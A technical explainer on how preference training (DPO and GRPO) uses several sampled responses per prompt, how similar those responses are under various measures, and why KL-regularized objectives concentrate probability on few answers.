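# Near-duplicate model samples and the diminishing returns of gradient updates in preference learning

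## How preference training uses several responses to one prompt

Preference training comes late in the making of a language model, after the model has learned to continue text and then to imitate good answers. It teaches the model from comparisons between answers, usually the model's own. For each prompt, the training program samples several complete responses from the model, a person or a program judges which are better, and an update to the model's parameters makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less probable. This is useful only if the responses differ in some way worth learning.

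Suppose the program samples sixteen responses to a prompt that asks how to make a small kitchen feel larger. Fourteen recommend pale paint and a mirror, each in slightly different words. One recommends taking the doors off the upper cabinets, and one recommends painting the ceiling black. The program stores and scores all sixteen, and group-based methods also train on all of them, though they contain only three different recommendations. The fourteen are near-duplicates, meaning that they differ from one another only in ways that don't count under a stated similarity measure and threshold. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from the Gap*, consider high similarity nearly unavoidable because one model produces the whole set.

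### Drawing the responses

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. From the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the model emits an end marker. The probability of a complete response $y$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

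$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\times\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,\,y_1)\times\cdots\times\pi_\theta(y_m\mid x,\,y_{<m})$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it, $m$ (also written $|y|$) is the number of tokens, and $\theta$ are the model's parameters. Researchers call the model being trained the policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses, as here.

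One setting controls how adventurous the draw is. If $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, the sampler gives that token the probability

$$p(v)=\frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and $T$ is the temperature. At $T=1$ the program samples from the policy's own distribution. Lower values favour tokens that were already likely, and higher values flatten the odds. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at $T=1$, they have 0.94 and 0.06 at $T=0.5$, and 0.67 and 0.33 at $T=2$.

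Temperature acts on individual tokens, though, so the wording can vary while the advice stays the same. The fourteen kitchen responses may all be worded differently, because there are thousands of ways to recommend a mirror. Training runs mostly use temperatures near $T=1$. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?*, drew sixteen responses per prompt at a temperature of 1.0, while Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, drew between five and 200 at 0.8.

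Most methods also keep a reference model, a frozen copy normally taken before preference training begins, and penalise the policy for departing from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A learned reward is accurate only for responses like those it was fitted on, so a policy that strays far can exploit the reward's errors. The penalty also helps preserve variety by keeping the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

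### Scoring the responses

The sixteen responses then have to be judged. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) lists human preferences, learned models and automatic checks as three common sources of reward.

This line of work began with human preferences. People read two responses and mark the better one. Nobody can express helpfulness as a formula to optimise, so Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference data as a proxy for helpfulness.

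Human judgement is slow, so developers usually fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. The Bradley–Terry model is usually used to relate these numbers to human choices. It sets the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ for prompt $x$ at $\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A large language model with written instructions can also score responses, without any fitting. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) trained a small Llama model using 30,823 chat prompts with eight responses each, and a larger model scored each response against a rubric.

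A program can score some responses without any judgment of taste, by comparing a final answer with the known one or running code against tests. The resulting score is called a verifiable reward. The kitchen question has no such test. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives two reasons for using these checks: every training prompt allowed an unambiguous test of correctness, and a separate reward model would have added noise that could dominate the gradient.

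Gholipour and colleagues point out that the training loop is the same whichever source supplies the reward. The pattern of scores, however, depends on the source. A check typically returns one of two values, so ties are common. A reward model returns a real number, so two near-duplicates seldom tie, but the gap between them may reflect wording or scoring error rather than quality. Much of the recent evidence on redundant responses comes from verifiable rewards, and this difference in scores is the main reason to be cautious about applying it to preferences.

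### From scores to a preference pair

One family of methods reduces the sixteen responses to two. The usual method, as Xiao and colleagues describe it, is to score $n$ responses with a reward model, mark the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest as rejected, and train on that pair; five responses per prompt are enough for a good gain. *BEACON* (2025) used this method with sixteen responses and dropped any prompt whose scores were all identical. In the kitchen example, the cabinet-door response is chosen, the black-ceiling response is rejected, and the fourteen mirror responses go unused. Without the two odd responses, the program would have paired two mirror responses.

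Xiao and colleagues found that pairing the highest-reward response with the lowest brought no steady improvement as they drew more responses, and made some models worse. A rejected response about two standard deviations below the prompt's mean reward worked better than the lowest one. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) studies online pair selection, in which each round draws new candidates from the current policy and a language model labels the selected pairs. In *GroupDPO*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) point out that any rule that selects a single pair discards what the remaining candidates could have added about relative quality.

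Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, turns the pair into an update without a reward model inside the training loop. Their derivation starts from the older goal of maximising expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence of the policy from the reference model. The policy $\pi_r$ that achieves this for a reward $r$ satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

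where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that nobody can afford to compute. But $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. What remains is a loss that the training program can minimise directly:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

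$$h(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\mathbb E$ is the average over preference pairs, $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The quantity $h(y)$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model on response $y$, and it is positive if the response has become more probable. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference model constrains the policy. While the policy still equals the reference model, $h$ is zero for both responses and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, for every pair, however similar the two responses are. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

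### From scores to a group update

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) trains on every response sampled for a prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to save memory. The established reinforcement-learning method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward for a response to each prompt. Updates then favour responses that beat this estimate. GRPO drops the second network and uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt as the estimate. It needs many responses per prompt because it uses them to calculate this average as well as to train the policy.

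The $G$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_G$ form a group. Response $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

that is, its distance from the group's mean in units of the group's standard deviation. Some later variants leave out the division. The program then adjusts the parameters to maximise

$$\mathcal J_{\text{GRPO}}=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathbb D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}]\Big\}\right]$$

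$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}$$

The expectation $\mathbb E$ averages over prompts and the groups of responses sampled for them. The policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the snapshot that generated the responses, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The function $\operatorname{clip}$ keeps this ratio in a range around 1, from 0.8 to 1.2 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. Once a token's ratio leaves this range in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the reward part of the gradient. The last term penalises drift from the reference model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathbb D_{\text{KL}}$ and weighted by $\beta$. Yang and colleagues note that many recent training runs omit this penalty.

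*DeepSeekMath* drew 64 responses to each mathematics question and scored them with a reward model, although most later work with GRPO on mathematics uses automatic checks. It made one update per batch of samples, so $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ coincide at that step, every ratio is 1 and the clipping has no effect. Apart from the penalty, each response's contribution to the gradient then pushes its own probability up or down in proportion to its advantage.

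Suppose a reward model gives each of the fourteen mirror responses a 6, the cabinet doors a 9 and the black ceiling a 3. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.06, so the cabinet doors get an advantage of +2.83 and the black ceiling gets −2.83. The mirror responses all get zero, so fourteen of the sixteen responses contribute no gradient from their rewards. A real reward model would scatter the mirror scores slightly around 6, which would weakly reinforce some mirror responses and weakly discourage others.

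With verifiable rewards, the advantages are different. Suppose the prompt is a sum, and fourteen of the sixteen responses reach the right answer by the same method while two are wrong. Rewards of 1 and 0 give a mean of 0.875, an advantage of +0.38 for each correct response and −2.65 for each wrong one. The fourteen near-duplicates now all push the update in the same direction. If all sixteen responses are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. In such a silent group, the program generates sixteen responses but gets no reward signal from them.

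When all the responses in a group are nearly alike, dividing by the standard deviation gives trivial differences in score the same weight as substantial ones. If eight responses score 6.01 and eight score 5.99, their advantages are +1 and −1, just as they would be for scores of 9 and 3.

Many models go through both kinds of update. According to *WildTrace* (2026), current recipes typically combine supervised fine-tuning on example answers, DPO and reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, used these three stages in that order, with verifiable rewards for reinforcement learning. It found that reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning.

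### Repeated text, repeated meaning, repeated gradient

Two responses can be redundant because they share most of their wording, mean the same thing, or would change the model in the same way. How a response changes the model depends on its score gradient, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. This gradient gives the direction in parameter space that makes the response more probable. DPO and GRPO both build their updates from these gradients, so a response's wording and meaning affect learning only through its score gradient.

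Two responses to the same prompt with identical tokens also have the same meaning and the same score gradient. Responses that are not identical can be similar in one of these respects and differ in another. "Take the two tablets together" and "Never take the two tablets together" share nearly all their words but give opposite advice. An answer in English and its French translation have the same meaning but share hardly any tokens.

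Whether a translation also gives a gradient similar to the original's depends on the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 web texts by translating them into Chinese, French and German, and by dropping words, swapping characters or adding odd capitals. They compared the gradient of each original with those of its altered versions and of unrelated English texts. In weaker models, some altered versions had gradients no more similar to the original's than those of unrelated texts, because surface features such as the language dominated the gradient. Texts with the same meaning gave more similar gradients as models became more capable. The experiment used the ordinary pretraining loss, but if the pattern also holds in preference training, fourteen paraphrases about mirrors are more redundant for a strong model than for a weak one.

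The evidence for GRPO comes from training with verifiable rewards. *BPPO* (2026) compared the gradients of responses to the same prompt and found that two correct responses, or two incorrect ones, had heavily overlapping gradient directions, while those of a correct and an incorrect response were more distinct. Yang and colleagues found that, among responses to one question with the same advantage, the share of tokens in common correlated strongly with gradient similarity. Shared wording is therefore an easily computed sign of similar gradients, but its absence does not reliably indicate different ones. In *SALT*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report groups of responses that were distinct as text but had highly redundant gradients.

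Responses that are closer in meaning can even be less similar in their gradients. Liang and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of thirty competition mathematics problems from three trained models, including one trained with plain GRPO and one trained with a variant that favours responses with unusual gradients. The variant's responses were slightly more alike than plain GRPO's by an external measure of meaning, with an average similarity of 0.769 against 0.738. They were much less alike by a gradient measure taken at the model's final layer, at 0.064 against 0.208. A filter based on meaning would have ranked the variant's responses as more repetitive.

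## How alike the responses to one prompt are

Whether two responses count as near-duplicates can depend on the measure and threshold used. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten answers per question from Mistral-7B, a small open model. All ten counted as the same answer on 1% of the questions when compared by wording, and on 78% or 92% when compared by meaning, depending on which program compared them.

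### Comparing two responses

The strictest test is exact match, character for character. Counting exact matches also gives a response's multiplicity, the number of times it occurs in a group. Short responses sometimes match exactly. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked for a motto about success, wealth and self-help, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." But exact match misses most of the repetition in longer responses, because two responses that differ by one comma fail the test.

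Edit distance, a less strict measure, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, usually divided by the length of the longer text. A changed comma hardly affects it, but two responses that give the same three tips in a different order can be far apart. The opposite instructions about the two tablets are close.

N-gram overlap largely ignores order. An n-gram is a run of $n$ adjacent words or characters. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of n-grams in two responses, their Jaccard similarity is the share of all the n-grams that occur in both:

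$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two responses can be compared by the fraction of their distinct pairs of adjacent characters, including spaces, that appear in both. "Hang a mirror" and "add a mirror" share 8 of 15 pairs, ignoring case, which gives 0.53. "Use a looking glass" gives the same advice as "hang a mirror", but they share only 4 of 26 pairs, or 0.15. The highest of the three scores is 0.67, for "hang a mirror" and "hang no mirror", which share 10 of 15 pairs but give opposite advice.

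A measure based on n-grams shows the same weakness on human writing. Crowd workers wrote five different continuations of a text, then chose one and paraphrased it five times. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) reports results for a subset in which variety of wording doesn't distinguish the varied sets from the paraphrased ones. The n-gram measure told them apart with an accuracy of about 0.51, where guessing gives 0.5. A measure based on sentence embeddings reached between 0.76 and 0.85.

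An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate network computes for a text, and training pushes the network to give texts of similar meaning similar lists. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Identical texts have a cosine similarity of 1, but much of the similarity between two responses that score 0.7 can come from the shared prompt alone. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median cosine was 0.70 when a language model sorted the responses by idea, and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Responses to unrelated prompts had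 a median of about 0.11. A high cosine may therefore reflect a shared topic, format and tone as well as a shared idea.

### Measuring a whole set

Clustering turns pairwise comparisons into a count of different responses. It needs a rule for when two responses belong together, which can be a threshold on n-gram overlap or cosine similarity, a test of whether each response implies the other, or a trained classifier. NoveltyBench, a benchmark of variety in model output, uses a classifier to count the meaningfully different responses in a sample. Khoriaty and colleagues report an accuracy of 79% for that classifier.

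Clustering also needs a rule for groups of more than two. Under single linkage, a response joins a cluster if it is close enough to any one member. A chain of small differences can then put two responses with little in common in the same cluster.

The single-cluster rate is the share of prompts for which all the sampled responses fall into one cluster. It detects only total collapse, so the kitchen prompt would count as varied even though its sixteen responses form clusters of fourteen, one and one. The effective number of clusters takes cluster sizes into account. It is $\exp(-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j)$, where $p_j$ is the share of responses in cluster $j$, which gives 3 for three equal clusters and about 1.6 for the kitchen responses.

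The Vendi score applies the same formula without first deciding which responses belong together. Arrange the pairwise similarities of $n$ responses in a matrix $K$, with ones on the diagonal, and divide the matrix by $n$. With a suitable similarity measure, such as cosine, its eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are never negative and add up to 1. The score is

$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

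with $0\ln 0$ taken as 0. Identical responses give 1, and $n$ responses with no similarity at all give $n$.

Suppose ten responses all have a similarity of 0.9 to one another. A vector of ten equal entries is an eigenvector of $K/10$, with eigenvalue $(1+9\times0.9)/10=0.91$. Every vector whose entries add up to zero is an eigenvector too, with eigenvalue $(1-0.9)/10=0.01$, and nine of these are independent. So there is one eigenvalue of 0.91 and nine of 0.01:

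$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\big(-0.91\ln0.91-9\times0.01\ln0.01\big)=\exp(0.086+0.414)\approx1.65$$

The ten responses count as about 1.65 different ones. Fifty responses with the same pairwise similarity would count as about 2.0, so scores are comparable only between sets of the same size.

Faults in the similarity measure carry over to the Vendi score. If ten responses express ten different ideas but have pairwise cosines of 0.7 because they answer the same prompt, they score about 3.2. The score can also rise when only the wording becomes more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues used a related measure, effective rank, which applies the same entropy formula to the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix. When they asked fifteen models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the effective rank of the pooled responses rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas, as labelled by a language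 model, rose from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance. The count of ideas is also uncertain because far more of the responses to the reworded prompt fitted no single idea.

Khoriaty and colleagues propose a measure that needs neither embeddings nor clusters. They give a base model (one trained only to continue text) the prompt and the responses one after another, and record how surprising each response is once the model has read the earlier ones. For the $k$-th response $r_k$ to prompt $p$, with $\|r_k\|$ its length in bytes and $q$ the base model's probability, the progressive conditional surprise is

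$$a_k=-\frac{1}{\|r_k\|}\log_2 q(r_k\mid p,\,r_1,\dots,r_{k-1})$$

The curve is averaged over many random orderings of the responses. It drops quickly towards zero if the responses repeat one idea and stays high if they have little in common. Random characters would also keep it high, so the final score is the last point of the curve multiplied by a coherence term, which is small when the base model assigns low probability to the individual responses.

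The score depends on how well the base model detects patterns and on the number of responses. In a set of ten that repeats three ideas, the last response is fairly predictable because similar ones came before it. On the human-written test sets, the score did worse than sentence embeddings in all nine comparisons. But it can detect a shared template or phrasing that an embedding might miss.

### Ten answers to each factual question

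Liu's study is about uncertainty. Sampling several answers and looking for disagreement can catch a wrong answer, but this fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Liu sampled ten answers of at most 40 tokens each, at a temperature of 1.0, for each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Most of the results are for Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba.

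The main measure used single-linkage clustering and linked two answers if the Jaccard similarity of their bigrams was at least 0.4. With this measure, 40% of the questions had only one cluster of answers, compared with 79% when clustering by embeddings with a cosine threshold of 0.85. On 322 questions, the answers formed several clusters by wording (3.3 on average) but only one by meaning.

Both figures depend heavily on the threshold. Measured by bigram overlap, the single-cluster rate fell from 59% at a threshold of 0.2 to 28.7% at 0.6. Measured by embeddings on 200 questions, it fell from 95.5% at 0.70 to 18.0% at 0.95. These figures come from Liu's appendix. In the main text, the rate rises as the threshold gets stricter, which is impossible because a stricter threshold merges fewer answers.

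On 200 questions, three classifiers of different sizes that tested for mutual implication found a single cluster in 6% to 9% of cases, compared with 28.5% for bigram overlap. Liu argues that this test is too strict because an answer that adds a detail does not follow from one that leaves it out, even if both make the same point. The objection is fair, but Liu's check on the embedding clusters supports those clusters only weakly. On questions where embeddings had put all ten answers together, 19% of the pairs implied each other, compared with 9% on questions with several clusters.

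| Answers compared | Rule for merging two answers | Questions with a single cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Main run, 790 questions | Bigram overlap of at least 0.4 | 40% |
| Main run, 790 questions | Embedding cosine of at least 0.85 | 79% |
| 200 questions | Bigram overlap of at least 0.4 | 28.5% |
| 200 questions | Embedding cosine of at least 0.95 | 18% |
| 200 questions | Each answer implies the other | 6–9% |
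| Mistral-7B, 200 questions | Bigram overlap of at least 0.4 | 1% |
| Mistral-7B, 50 questions | Embedding cosine of at least 0.85 | 78% or 92%, depending on the embedding model |

The last row comes from a test with two unrelated embedding models. Liu takes the high rates from both as confirmation, but the number of clusters one model found for a question had almost no correlation (0.03) with the number the other found. This is weaker evidence against the measure than it looks, because the counts vary little when nearly every question has a single cluster. But it gives no reason to trust either model's count for a particular question.

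It is also somewhat unclear what the headline measure was. Liu defines it on pairs of characters. But in a separate test of Mistral-7B on 30 questions, the overlap of character pairs averaged about 0.6, and 63% of the questions had a single cluster at a threshold of 0.6. The rate should have been higher still at the lower threshold of 0.4, yet the comparison between models gives Mistral-7B only 1%. The gap would make sense if the main figures rest on pairs of words, or if the answers in the smaller test were longer. Liu ran that test to check whether compressing the models to 4-bit precision, as in most of the experiments, had affected the results. Compression made no difference at a threshold of 0.7, but at 0.6 the 4-bit model had a single cluster on 63% of the questions, compared with 27% for the 8-bit model.

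### What changes the single-cluster rate

Sampling settings made a moderate difference. With five answers to each of 50 questions, the rate fell from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 46% at 0.7, 42% at 1.0 and 38% at 1.5. Drawing more answers lowered the rate only slightly. On the full set, it was 46.3% with three answers, 41.9% with five, and 40.0% with either seven or ten. Nucleus sampling, which here drew only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, raised the rate on 200 questions from 28.5% to 33.5%.

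Length mattered much more. When Liu limited Qwen3-14B to 40, 100 and 200 tokens on the same 50 questions, the share of questions whose ten answers all fell into one cluster by bigram overlap dropped from 32% to 10% and then 8%. The average number of clusters per question rose from 3.0 to 8.3. Longer answers have more room to differ in wording and detail, even when they make the same main point. Clustering by embeddings still put all of Mistral-7B's answers in one cluster for 33.5% of 200 questions at 200 tokens. The headline figure of 40% comes from answers of one or two sentences, so it is a poor guide to how often wording converges in preference training, where responses often run to hundreds of tokens.

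Liu's clearest result comes from comparing a finished model with its base version on the same 200 questions. Responses from the base version of Qwen3-14B formed a single cluster on 1.0% of questions, compared with 28.5% for the finished model. The average number of clusters fell from 9.3 to 3.6. These differences reflect all the training after pretraining, of which preference training is only a part. LLaMA-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B had lower single-cluster rates than the finished Qwen model, at 5.5% and 1.0%, and Mistral's rate matched that of Qwen's base model.

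To separate the effects of the training stages, Liu used Zephyr, whose developers published each step of its training from Mistral-7B. The single-cluster rate was 0.0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO on about 60,000 preference pairs. Liu concludes that DPO drives the collapse, but the last two rates represent only three and eight of 200 questions, and the average number of clusters fell about equally in the two stages, from 9.28 to 8.63 in fine-tuning and then to 8.01 in DPO.

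Liu also measured the entropy of Zephyr's next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are plausible and low when one is nearly certain. It fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after fine-tuning and 0.776 after DPO. About two thirds of the base model's entropy remained after DPO, so a model's answers can grow more alike even while its next-token probabilities stay fairly spread out.

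A second chain of models, Tulu 3, showed the opposite pattern. It starts from Llama-3.1-8B and goes through fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Its single-cluster rate never exceeded 0.5%. The average number of clusters fell from 9.46 to 9.02 in fine-tuning and rose to 9.31 after the two later stages, which Liu did not measure separately.

Khoriaty and colleagues provide a third case, using a different measure of variety. They drew ten responses per prompt at each stage of OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter open model, and cut each prompt's responses to equal length before scoring them. On 150 general instructions, the average variety score was 0.481 for the base model, 0.329 after fine-tuning, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The stages ranked in the same order on a smaller set of prompts chosen to invite variety.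 Most of the loss came from fine-tuning, and almost none from reinforcement learning. The three cases together support a loss of variety after pretraining, but the share due to preference training differs between them.

### Fifty responses to each open-ended prompt

Preference learning matters most for prompts with many acceptable answers, so short factual answers are an odd test of it. Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 such open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations and used 100 of them to test more than 70 models. Each model wrote 50 responses per prompt at temperature 1.0, with nucleus sampling at 0.9. The researchers averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of responses from the same model to the same prompt.

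For the 25 models in the main analysis, that average exceeded 0.8 for 79% of model-prompt pairs. Larger models gave more similar responses. The average exceeded 0.8 on 39% of prompts for Llama-3.2-1B, 81% for Llama-3.3-70B, and 87% for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. For the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, the figure was 63%, although the model hardly ever produced a single cluster in Liu's test. The two results are compatible because the prompts and measures differ, but they give very different impressions of the model.

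Rewording the prompt made responses only slightly less similar. Jiang and colleagues took 30 of the prompts, had a language model write four paraphrases of each, and drew 20 responses to every version from 42 models. The average similarity was 0.821 between responses to the same wording and 0.781 between responses to the original and responses to its paraphrases.

Newer models behave similarly. Schaeffer and colleagues asked fifteen models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for metaphors on twelve topics and found an average within-model similarity of 0.805. They accept the measurement but question what it means, because pairs with different ideas already score around 0.7. Some excess similarity remains under their stricter comparison. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas, even though the sampling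 method was meant to increase variety.

An average cosine of 0.8 can come from fifty mild rewordings of one idea, or from one dominant idea with a few real alternatives. Preference training can learn more from the second kind of set, and telling the two apart requires reading the responses. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each of 750 metaphors about time compared it to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and other comparisons included sculptors, pickpockets, weavers and fires. The kitchen example has the same pattern. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics, and much of the variety came from five models that tended to list several metaphors. Among responses that gave a single metaphor, the river's share was 85.1% and the effective number of comparisons was 1.86. The labels pool fifteen models, so they do not show how often any one model would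 produce the alternatives.

Neither study compares models with people on the same prompts, so we can't tell whether the models are unusually repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that time as a river is among the oldest human metaphors, and that people asked the same question might also give similar answers. However people would respond, fifty river metaphors from a model offer few contrasts for training.

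### Prompts with one right answer

On many prompts, a good model should give similar responses each time. When Jiang and colleagues filtered their conversations for open-ended prompts, they set aside 8,817 that were not open-ended, about a quarter of the total. Some were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a single cell is visible under a microscope. Some had one precise answer, such as the number of atoms in 6.71 grams of sulfur. Others were writing tasks that specified the content, such as an email thanking a colleague for a quick reply and confirming receipt of an invoice.

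Much of Liu's material is of this kind. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the model answered ten times that they pass harmlessly through the body. When asked what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride, its answers were split between the famous misquotation and the historical version. Liu also tested Mistral-7B on 200 questions from WebQuestions, a set of factual queries that people had typed into a search engine. For 58% of them, including one about what language is spoken in Cuba, the answers formed a single cluster when grouped by embeddings.

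Some prompts allow more reasonable answers than others, but the similarity of the responses depends only loosely on how many. Jiang and colleagues asked three people per prompt how many different reasonable answers it allowed. The models' average similarity was 0.800 on prompts where at least one of the three said more than twenty, and 0.837 on the rest. The gap should have been much wider if models varied their responses in line with the number of reasonable answers.

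## Why trained models give nearly the same response again and again

A model gives nearly the same response every time if its policy puts most of its probability on a few responses. Several parts of training can cause this, and the objective is the easiest to analyse. When training maximises reward under a penalty for departing from the reference model, the optimal policy has an exact formula and can concentrate its probability on far fewer responses than the reference model does.

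### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the training program maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the expected reward and the second is the KL penalty. Since $r(y)=\beta\log\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

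The products in the denominator do not add up to 1, but dividing them by their sum $Z$ gives a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Substituting this gives $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathbb D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\|\pi^*]$. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $J$ is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$. DPO trains toward the same optimum, using the rewards that best fit the preference pairs.

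The exponential turns modest differences in reward into large differences in probability. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and $\beta$ is 0.1:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | $\exp(r/\beta)$ | Product | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 22,026 | 11,013 | 0.923 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2,981 | 894 | 0.075 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 148 | 30 | 0.002 |

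The probability of response A rises from 50% to 92%. The chance that two independent samples coincide is the sum of the squared probabilities, which rises from 0.38 to 0.86. In about 28% of groups of sixteen, every response would be A, compared with one in 65,536 groups under the reference model. The result depends heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta=1$, the probability of A would reach only 58%, and at $\beta=0.01$, the probability of B would be about one in a billion.

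*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that the penalty prevents collapse, because an exponential is never zero and every response that the reference model allows therefore keeps some probability. These probabilities are indeed above zero, but they can be too small for a response to appear often when a training program draws sixteen samples. Response C keeps a probability of 0.25%, so it would appear in about 4% of groups.

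### A narrow target by construction

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ask what policy this kind of training would produce if it worked perfectly. They compare two responses at the optimum, where $Z$ cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

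If two responses start out equally likely, their rewards alone determine which becomes more likely. With $\beta$ at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward response more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

If two responses have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. Correct answers usually receive equal rewards when the rewards are verifiable, so a correct solution that is ten times rarer than another under the reference model is still ten times rarer at the optimum.

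When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, the more probable response at the optimum depends on $\beta$. In one of their examples, the initially likelier response has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and the rarer one has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely at the optimum if $\beta=0.25/1.90\approx0.13$. The optimum favours the initially likelier response when $\beta$ is larger and the higher-reward response when it is smaller, and both keep a substantial share of the probability only when $\beta$ is near 0.13.

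GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that, with common settings, the optimum of the training objective is narrow by construction. The argument is strong for graded rewards and a small $\beta$. It is weaker when all correct answers receive the same reward, because the optimum then removes the wrong answers but is no narrower among the correct ones than the reference model.

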